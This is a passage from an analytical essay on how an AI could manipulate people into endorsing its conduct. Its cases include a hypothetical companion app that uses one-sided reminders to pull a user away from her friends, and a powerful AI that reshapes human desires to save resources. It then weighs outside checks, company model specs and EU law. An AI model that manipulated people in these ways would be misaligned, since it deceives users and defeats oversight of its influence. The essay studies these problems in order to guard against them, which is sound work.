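so it needs only one cheaper treatment within reach. But it may have to persuade nearly everyone. If a few thousand people insisted on staying on a living Earth, and the AI cared about each person's endorsement separately, it might have to preserve most of the planet for them and would save very little. If it cared only about the overall level of approval, it could ignore them.

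Existing experiments don't show whether people are malleable enough for a much more capable AI to get them to endorse almost anything, because none tried to talk people out of their deepest attachments or lasted for years. People brought up in different societies endorse very different lives, but this is better evidence about what an upbringing can do than about what anyone could talk an adult into.

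A capable AI could also tailor its appeal to one person's values and weaknesses, whereas advertisers have to appeal to many people at once, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting that AI will become superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence, and Yudkowsky saying that a superintelligence could be extremely persuasive. These are informed opinions, but nobody has measured such an ability.

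### Would a kind AI take it?

Christiano's best answer is that a kind AI would not be satisfied with just any sincere endorsement. He pointed out that people who try to respect someone's preferences usually respect their autonomy too. Another participant asked why anyone who cared about an alien's preferences couldn't also care about how the alien reflects, since it has preferences about that too.

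The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a nice agent as one that gives other agents' preferences some weight in themselves, so the fact that aliens don't want to die is a reason not to kill them. A nice agent also helps others on their own terms when this takes little effort, and respects their boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money filling their backyards with paperclips. Nice neighbours might think this a terrible waste, but they would leave the paperclips alone even once they were powerful enough to remove them. He calls the wish to interfere a "meddling preference". Respecting a person's boundaries presumably means leaving her values alone as well as her backyard.

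Carlsmith accepts some influence on each other's values; a complete ban would rule out most friendships. In a later essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, he argues that it matters whether people actively consent to an exchange that might change them, understand what they are getting into, and can stay out of it. The method also matters to him, and he is happy for others to try thought experiments on him but not to adjust his neurons directly.

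An AI that was nice in this way would respond to what people want now, so it couldn't satisfy its concern for them by giving them wants that are easier to meet. The argument would then fail at its second step. It is much harder to say whether a slightly kind AI would be nice in this way. Training gives a system plenty of information about whether people approve and very little about how they came to approve, so it might learn to care only about approval. But human writing is full of people who resent manipulation, and a model that picked up kindness from that writing could easily have picked up an aversion to manipulation too.

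Christiano's position is stronger because keeping people alive would take so few of the AI's resources. If getting approval by altering people's minds saved less than a billionth of those resources, an AI willing to give up even a millionth of them to leave people's minds alone would choose not to do it. The argument against him therefore works only if the AI cares about approval but is almost completely indifferent to how it gets it. Such an AI is possible, but it would be stranger than one that merely cares about people very little.

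An AI might also not look for the option that uses the fewest resources. One participant in the exchange remarked that a nice person doesn't try to maximize niceness, or anything else, when being nice. Similarly, a father who could train his children to be happy with less food doesn't usually think of that as a way to save resources. This reply is more convincing for a single AI in secure control than for many competing AIs. If the AIs that used fewer resources on people grew slightly faster, they might gradually crowd out the others, even if none of them had set out to save resources.

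Some attachments may resist persuasion, however skilful. Most parents, for instance, would probably refuse to stop loving their children, and nobody has shown that an AI could change this. But the AI wouldn't need to, because it could offer the whole family a life together that uses fewer resources. The parents' love might even make them easier to persuade once the children wanted it. Attachments to particular places would be a greater obstacle. If a farmer can't imagine life without her own olive trees, the AI has a reason to keep the trees, and the soil and weather they depend on.

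### A pill that replaces what someone loves

If the AI did overcome such attachments and people were more satisfied afterwards, it might claim to have done them good. The philosopher Richard Arneson described a case in 2006 that tests this claim. He imagined that he was married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace all these desires with desires for only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are so easy to satisfy that the pill would raise his lifetime level of satisfaction.

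Suppose a good life is simply one with as much satisfied desire as possible, and that his present desires would be satisfied at 80 out of 100 and his new ones at 95. Then he should take the pill, however much he loves Sam. John Rawls objected in 1982 that such views turn people into "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for a promise of greater satisfaction.

On a preference-affecting view, by contrast, satisfying people's existing preferences is good, but creating new preferences and then satisfying them is no benefit. Only Arneson's existing attachments count for or against taking the pill. If the pill would leave those at 10 and refusing it would leave them at 80, he should refuse. He wouldn't be neglecting his future self in the way a young man does when he saves nothing for his old age, because the young man will have an old person's needs whatever he does now, while Arneson will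 want the sermons only if he takes the pill.

On this view, an AI would do people no good by taking the easiest route and giving them wants that are easier to satisfy. But the view is hard to accept in full, because it implies that a woman who wanders into a concert with no interest in music, and then loves it for the rest of her life, gains nothing from the love itself. One compromise is to count newly created satisfactions only when they outweigh the losses by a large margin. That might work for concerts, but an AI that could create very strong desires and easily satisfy them could clear almost any margin.

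Some philosophers reply that we can't compare Arneson's life before the pill with his life after it, because his values would be too different. As Arneson noticed, if they were right, we would have no reason to feel sorry for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident, which seems wrong. We also couldn't object on the friend's behalf if an AI had put the pill in his coffee.

### Children who grow up with the AI

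The pill takes something from Arneson because he already loves Sam. A newborn has no such attachments to lose, so a preference-affecting view gives little protection against an AI that raises children to want whatever takes few resources to provide.

Checking with people beforehand doesn't help either. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a test of endorsement could cover a period instead of only the final moment, but for these children every possible period begins after the influence did. Carlsmith describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. Parents who wonder whether to teach their daughter to share can't find out whether she is secretly a committed egoist, because there may be no fact yet. An AI that tried to influence people only in ways they would already endorse couldn't apply that rule to her.

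The change could also be so slow that nobody objects. Suppose each generation grows up with 2 percent less living space than its parents had, and finds this comfortable. After 35 generations people would have about half the space, and perhaps no generation would have felt it had lost much. Soares's creatures endorsed every step of a change they went through themselves, whereas here each step would happen to different people.

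Lewis worried about something similar in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation of "conditioners" with enough scientific control over human nature to decide the values of everyone who came after them. He compared one kind of upbringing to grown birds teaching their young to fly, as they do themselves, and another to a poultry-keeper making young birds one way or another "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". He thought only a belief in objective moral truth could keep teachers from treating their pupils in the second way.

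Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and denies that people are slaves just because someone else chose their values in advance. Creating Bob, who loves joy, is different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain so that she loves it too. Bob can think for as long as he likes and act on what he concludes, even if his creator knew how he would choose. A generation that grew up content with very little would be like Bob, so it would be wrong to say the AI had brainwashed them.

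Still, Carlsmith thinks someone can be a tyrant over the future without altering any existing person. His example is a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself, who would all endorse his regime. Their endorsement can't determine whether the dictator acted well, just as the endorsement of children who grow up with the AI can't determine whether the AI did.

Lewis's contrast is useful even to someone who doesn't share his view of moral truth, because it concerns the purpose of the teaching. Parents often teach their children to be content with what they have, which may be good advice. To judge an AI that taught the same thing, we would want to know whether it would have done so if contented people had been more expensive to look after. If it would instead have taught them to want more, it was shaping them for its own purposes, as Lewis's poultry-keeper shapes his birds.

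### An AI that can foresee every effect

One reader of the exchange between Christiano and Soares suggested that a helper who was afraid of spoiling someone's preferences could simply leave them alone. A very capable AI might not be able to do this in any meaningful sense. Suppose Ana asks one whether to take a job abroad, and it can predict what follows from each honest way of answering:

- If it begins with the salary, she will go, and in five years she will be ambitious and glad she went.
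- If it begins with her sister, she will stay, and in five years family will matter most to her and she will be glad she stayed.
- If it declines to answer, she will ask a colleague, who will talk her into going.

Ordinary advisers influence people too, but unlike this AI, they seldom know in advance what their influence will be. As with Mary's health insurance, Ana's later endorsement can't settle what the AI should say, because she would be glad either way. If the AI said nothing, it would only be leaving the decision to the colleague.

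Carlsmith makes a similar point about future generations. Stepping back leaves their values to chance, natural forces or whoever else is still trying to influence them. He thinks this is often wise, and a good way to avoid becoming a tyrant, but sees no reason why it must always be better. Other people are agents too, and natural forces operate without regard to how anyone's life goes.

Even so, an AI can foresee an effect without aiming for it. It could begin with whichever fact bears most on what Ana asked, or choose at random between the two honest openings. Over a million such conversations, choosing at random would lead people in both directions, whereas an AI looking for savings would keep steering them towards the lives that cost it least. But if the AI knew that one opening would lead to years of misery, choosing at random would be negligent. It could also tell Ana that the order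 of the facts is likely to sway her, and let her choose where to begin. It would probably foresee the effect of that too, but she would at least know what was happening while she could still object.

### Reflection with a guide

Soares thought that helpers would probably need something like extrapolated volition to do right by a weaker species. On that approach, an AI could disregard an endorsement it had talked someone into if that person would reject it on reflection.

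But reflection may not always lead to the same conclusions. Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, expected that even two people who thought for a very long time about what kindness requires might still disagree, depending on their culture, surroundings and starting views. He also expected people to endorse whatever conclusions their own reflection led them to. If so, an idealized Ana would approve of whatever conclusions she reached, just as the real Ana approved of her evenings in autumn.

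Suppose the AI works out what Ana would want after a year of careful thought with full information. If she spent the year talking mainly to her sister, she would want to see her friends four evenings a week. If she thought alone, she would settle on two, and if the companion guided her, on none. She has the same facts in each case, but considers them in a different order and with different company. An AI that could choose her guide could therefore choose the answer, and still say truthfully that it was serving what she would want on reflection. It wouldn't even have to persuade her, because the Ana who changes her mind exists only in its prediction. Idealized preferences could therefore make the easiest route to endorsement even easier.

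The AI would have less freedom if it could act only on conclusions that Ana would reach with any reasonable guide, much as coherent extrapolated volition requires different people's wishes to converge. The three Anas might agree that she should be able to reach her friends whenever she likes, and that nobody should mislead her about them. They disagree about how many evenings to spend with them, so the AI would have to leave that to her. The AI would get far fewer instructions this way than from a complete account of her ideal life, but it couldn't have obtained them just by picking a convenient guide. It would still matter who chose the guides, because an AI that chose them itself could leave out her sister.

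## What checks outside the AI could break the circle?

Other people could choose who guides Ana's reflection and test whether her endorsement has any support apart from the influence that produced it. These checks don't require the AI to be kind, or its developers to have found a training objective that gives it nothing to gain from changing her mind. But they can fail in other ways, and researchers have tested few of them directly.

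### Someone else asks

In the 1870s, an Englishwoman named Miss Allcard belonged to a religious sisterhood and gave her property to its superior, Miss Skinner. The rules forbade the sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Allcard later left and sued to recover what remained of the money. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal accepted that she had given it willingly. But it held that someone with so much influence over a giver could not simply rely on that willingness when the giver had received no independent advice.

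Under the same principle, an AI that influences what someone endorses could not also certify that endorsement. A separate organisation would ask Ana what she endorses, keep her answers and decide what the companion may treat as permission. If she seemed content, the companion could no longer conclude by itself that her request from spring had lapsed. The models that Williams and colleagues trained readily justified their own harmful advice, which is some reason not to trust the companion with that judgement.

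But separation doesn't change Ana's answer. In autumn she would tell a certifier she had never met the same thing she tells the companion, and months of going over her reasons with the companion would have prepared her well for the question. The certifier might also depend on the companion's maker for its fees, or run on the same model. The certifier is useful mainly because it can collect evidence that didn't come from the companion.

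### People who never used the companion

Some of that evidence could come from people like Ana who never had a companion. Suppose researchers find 400 people who wish they wanted their friends' company more, and give the companion to half of them at random. Six months later, 90 of the 200 people with the companion no longer have that wish, compared with 30 of the 200 without it. The gap is 30 percentage points, and allowing for chance, the true effect is probably between about 22 and 38 points.

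The companion therefore changed what some people endorse. About 30 of the users would have changed without it, so it caused at least 60 of the 90 changes, and more if it also kept some people from changing. The trial can't show which changes the companion caused. If we knew only that Ana was one of the 90, the chance that the companion caused her change would be at least two in three.

Nor does the gap show that the change was bad for anyone. To learn about that, the researchers could use messages and diaries from before the trial to sort people by how well their friends had treated them. These invented results show how many in each group stopped wishing they wanted their friends' company more:

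| | 100 people with good friends | 100 people with unreliable friends | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companion | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A companion whose effect depends on the friends | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| A companion whose effect doesn't | 45 | 45 | 90 |

Both companions produce the same 30-point gap. Most of the people who changed with one companion had a reason to, but people using the other gave up on good friends as readily as on bad ones, so we can't learn anything about their friends from their new endorsements. We can therefore test endorsements by checking whether people were more likely to change when they had a good reason to. A companion can't pass this test just by being persuasive, at least where there is an outside record of what would count as a good reason. Such records exist for cancelled plans, but probably not for a change of religion.

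The comparison would mislead if people chose whether to use the companion, because those who chose it might be lonelier to begin with. A company could avoid this by making a random half of its new customers wait six months. A harder problem is that influence spreads from users to non-users. Kanwal and Tran point out that people who share an environment develop their preferences together. If a woman without a companion finds that her friends now spend their evenings with theirs, she may give up on seeing them, and the trial would understate the effect. Once nearly everyone has a companion, there would be hardly anyone left to compare them with. The month-long ChatGPT study that Shi and colleagues report already lacked an unexposed group.

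### Telling people, then asking again

A certifier could also show Ana what the companion did and ask whether she still approves. She would need to see the full record, including what the companion left out, and to know what its maker gained from her staying in. If nobody intended the influence, the maker would have no aim to disclose, but it could still tell her what it rewarded the companion for and what the trial found about people like her.

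Disclosure matters because Ana may not know what she is approving. Suppose again that the companion's talk is as likely to have been good as bad, and that the companion could win her approval 95 percent of the time either way. If, after seeing the record, she would approve 90 percent of the time when the talk was good and 50 percent when it was bad, her approval would be useful but far from conclusive evidence, raising the probability that the talk was good from 50 percent to about 64 percent.

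OpenAI asks its models for a modest version of this in its Model Spec, the public document on how they should behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. This works well for a single answer, but hundreds of conversations changed Ana's mind, and none of them rested on an assumption she could have corrected.

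General warnings often fail, and explaining an influence afterwards doesn't reliably undo it, so a notice in the terms of service would probably do very little. A disclosure that the companion wrote could be as selective as its reminders were. If the companion had also changed Ana's standards, she might read the record and not mind, like the altered Lena.

### Time away

A waiting period separates an endorsement from the conversation that produced it. The shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues found would probably have faded by morning, but the changes in moral judgement that Teng and colleagues reported may not have faded even after two weeks. Waiting therefore filters out brief influences but not lasting ones, which matter more. If Ana's approval disappeared after two weeks without the companion, that would be a good reason to distrust it, but if it lasted, that would be a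 much weaker reason to trust it.

The best evidence on time away comes from social media. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook for a month followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. The study, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), also found that they used Facebook less once they were free to return. Some had apparently reconsidered what it was worth to them. But a month away can also create new habits, so it does not return people to an uninfluenced state.

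Ana would find it harder to get a fair comparison, because the companion changed her circumstances as well as her mind. If her friends have stopped inviting her, she will mostly be alone during a fortnight without the companion, and she may come back to it only because she has nobody else to talk to. She would have to start seeing people again before she could learn much from the time away.

Allcard lost her case because she waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to sue. She had been free to take advice during that time, and two of the three judges treated the delay as acceptance of the gift. An endorsement that survives six years of freedom and access to outside advice seems to have some support of its own, but few companies would wait that long for one.

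For anything shorter, it would help to make mistakes easy to undo. Ana's permission could expire after three months unless she renewed it on a day when she hadn't used the companion. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar idea called "empowerment under uncertainty". When an AI is unsure what someone prefers, or the person's preferences conflict or keep changing, it should favour actions that keep the person's options open, including the ability to form new beliefs and preferences. Otherwise the companion could leave Ana able to call all her friends but with no inclination to. But the protection weakens as the AI becomes more confident about what someone prefers, as it could by autumn, when Ana is consistent, contented and easy to predict.

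An AI could at least suggest a pause. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends that when someone faces an unusually consequential choice, an AI adviser ask whether they should make it quickly, alone or with only the information they have. That would have been a good question for the companion to ask Ana in June, though she would have answered it in another conversation with it.

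### Rules made beforehand

In spring, Ana could have written rules about how the companion may change her. For example, the companion could answer any question about her friends but couldn't bring up their faults unprompted. To relax that rule, she would have to fill in a plain form, wait two weeks and talk to her sister. Permission given under these rules would rest partly on what she wanted before the influence began.

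OpenAI gives limited force to rules that users set against their own later impulses. Under the new Model Spec, as Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes it, a user might ask the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later request a chocolate cake, the model asks once and orders it if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it doesn't ask. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, so that cancelling an earlier rule takes considerable effort.

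His objection is stronger for some rules than for others. An AI that enforced a rule against sweets against the user's present wishes would be overruling her about what she eats, but a rule against unprompted criticism of Ana's friends restricts only the companion. If Ana changes her mind about her friends, she can still avoid them or ask anyone what is wrong with them, so she loses very little by having the companion keep to the rule for two more weeks.

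It also makes sense to let people tighten a rule at once but loosen it only after a delay. British gambling sites must let customers lower a deposit limit immediately but make them wait at least 24 hours to raise it. The phone limits and gamblers' panic buttons described earlier show that many people will accept restraints on their own behaviour. We don't know whether they would write good rules about how an AI may change their values.

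Ana might well write bad rules. In spring she may not have guessed that a true remark about a cancelled dinner could matter, or she may have been too loyal to a friend who treated her badly. Rules she could never change would hold her to that mistake, but if she could change them in conversation with the companion, they would protect her only about as well as her other endorsements did. She therefore needs a way to revise them that doesn't involve the companion. She should also be able to replace her sister as the person she consults, after the same delay. This approach doesn't help a child who had a companion before she could write.

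### A second opinion

Someone else can supply considerations that the companion left out, even if nobody recorded what it said. Ana's sister might remind her of the good evenings. A second AI could do the same, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* used an interface to show that quick, specific warnings about a chatbot's tactics can greatly reduce the chatbot's effect.

But other AI systems may share the companion's bias. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in the same direction. Suppose Ana asks three systems whether her friends are worth the trouble, and each wrongly says no 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1 percent of the time. If three quarters of each system's errors come from a bias they all share, they will be wrong together about 15 percent of the time,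 so three matching answers would be hardly more reliable than one.

It would help to give the second system the companion's full record, not its summary, and tell it to make the best case for the friends. The system would then look for the fourteen good evenings even if it shared the companion's bias. It can't settle who is right, because it would argue for any friend, but it can bring up facts that Ana can check.

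Ana's sister has her own biases and would like more of Ana's company, but she probably doesn't share the companion's biases. Skinner's sisterhood needed a rule against outside advice, but the companion can weaken this check just by leaving Ana with the impression that her sister is jealous.

### Limits on the amount of influence

In *Constructive Alignment* (February 2026), Kanwal and Tran would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only if it keeps options open and stays within the limits already described on inner conflict, later dissatisfaction, changes in preferences and factual errors.

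Their model also suggests where outsiders could intervene. It describes each step as

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m),

where x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b their beliefs, with a prime marking each at the next step. The AI's action is *a*, and *m* is the structure of the interaction, including how the product presents information and asks questions. Training determines how the AI chooses *a*, but designers and institutions choose *m*. A regulator who couldn't interpret anything inside the companion could still require a monthly break, or a form for renewing permission. The companion might learn to work around these, because Kanwal and Tran allow the AI to take the effects of presentation into account when it predicts what its actions will do.

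The limits are only as independent as the measurements they rely on. Nobody can observe Ana's preferences directly, so the system has to infer them from her behaviour, feedback and language, and the companion affects all three.

Somebody must also choose the baseline. Suppose Ana's opinion of her friends fell 20 points further than it would have without the companion, but only 12 points further than it would have with a talkative new flatmate. With a limit of 15 points, the companion fails against the first baseline and passes against the second. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparison with no intervention is useful for limiting manipulation but unsuitable where addiction, discrimination or violence would otherwise continue. Choosing a baseline therefore requires a view about which changes are improvements, and that view shouldn't come from the company that sells the companion. Kanwal and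 Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the sizes of the limits, but suggest that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules about influence. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a long statement of the values the company wants Claude to have, which it uses in training. That statement, *Claude's Constitution*, defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition resembles Chwang's account of brainwashing and, like it, does not cover Ana's case, because nobody bypassed her reason.

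The rule against deception fits Ana's case better. Claude must not create false impressions, even through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis", so the rule would prohibit the twelve one-sided reminders. It avoids circularity because it depends on what the AI did, regardless of what Ana came to think of it. It also applies to companion apps, since companies that build on Claude may give it a relationship persona only if it stays honest.

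Another sentence is more vulnerable to the circle: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Anthropic's example, someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it, seems harmless. But if Claude had shaped someone's idea of good reflection, it could pass this test through its own influence. The passage also says that when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. A companion that followed this advice would have a reason to keep mentioning Ana's friends even after she seemed content without them.

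Anthropic also asks Claude to treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn’t feel comfortable sharing", or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. Whether Ana would be upset depends on standards that the AI may have changed. Claude's own discomfort doesn't depend on her standards, but relying on it leaves the influencer to judge itself. The test is safer as a reason for suspicion, which is how Anthropic presents it, than as a way to clear an influence of blame.

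OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made human agency one of its five central values, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had promised not to let its models be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy", and Mowshowitz found these basic commitments unchanged. That promise could become circular if OpenAI counted a user's later contentment as proof that nobody had undermined her autonomy.

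The new text is more careful about reflection. A model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An AI that followed this rule couldn't justify its conduct by citing its prediction of what an idealized Ana would want. But it could still help the real Ana reflect until she agreed with it, and then treat the decision as entirely her own. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants models to follow instructions and not to pursue the good of humanity independently. That protects Ana from an AI's theory of what is good for her, but it gives more weight to her current requests, and therefore to whatever led her to make them.

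Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models, now old, against their makers' published rules, with other language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's and did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. A test built from separate prompts would miss one-sidedness that appears only over months in an AI companion whose individual remarks are all acceptable.

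### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions all hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others. A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

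The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's provisions on fines since August of that year. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025, but the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as its severity, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Open persuasion that respects people's autonomy remains lawful. A company can break the ban without intending the harm. The guidelines also discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques by exploiting human feedback in training.

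This wording largely avoids circularity. The conditions concern impaired judgement, a changed decision and harm, so a company can't answer the charge just by showing that its users are now content. A trial like the one with 400 people could also help show what users would otherwise have decided.

The Act might still not help Ana. A court would have to find that true but one-sided remarks were a manipulative or deceptive technique, and that they appreciably impaired her ability to decide. It would also have to find that seeing her friends less is a significant harm, even though she says she enjoys her evenings. The case would be much stronger if she had sunk into depression, or had signed over her savings as Allcard did. The Act also requires a decision, and Ana may never have made one, because she stayed in one Tuesday and it gradually became a habit.

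### Ana and the cost of checking

Each check would cost Ana or someone else some help or some privacy:

| Check | How it might work for Ana | Lost help | Lost privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | An outside service asks what she endorses every three months | The companion adapts more slowly when she changes her mind | The service learns what she wishes she wanted |
| Comparison | Half of new customers wait six months for a companion | Some lonely people go without company | Researchers need details of users' friendships, including friends who never agreed to take part |
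| Disclosure | She sees the reminders and the evenings the companion never mentioned | She may find it harder to talk freely | Someone must keep months of conversation and match it to her messages |
| Time away | She spends two weeks without the companion | She has no companion on a bad night | Almost none |
| Rules in advance | She bars unprompted criticism of her friends | The companion keeps quiet about a friend who really is using her | Almost none |
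| Second opinion | She consults her sister and another AI | She loses time, and perhaps her temper | Both learn how she spends her evenings |

Disclosure threatens privacy the most, because the record that could expose the companion's influence would also show in detail how to influence Ana. Her own phone could store the record and compare it with her messages, so that only she saw the result. The fortnight away should allow for emergencies, because otherwise that check could do more harm than the companion.

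Ana wouldn't need all these checks before letting the companion recommend a film. Since the advance rules and the fortnight reduce her privacy so little, she might use them whenever she renews a permission, and use the full record only for a decision she couldn't easily reverse, such as moving to a city where she knows nobody.

Suppose that in October she reads the record, sees her friends several times, argues with her sister and still prefers her evenings at home. She also says she has disliked noisy restaurants since she was a student, and her sister confirms it. Her endorsement now has some support that didn't come from the companion, so the companion can reasonably stop the reminders.

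But suppose her only reason is that she thinks most clearly when she talks to the companion. The companion should still stop the reminders if she tells it to, though it shouldn't go back to bringing up her friends' faults. The outside service shouldn't record her answer as evidence that the months of talk were good for her.
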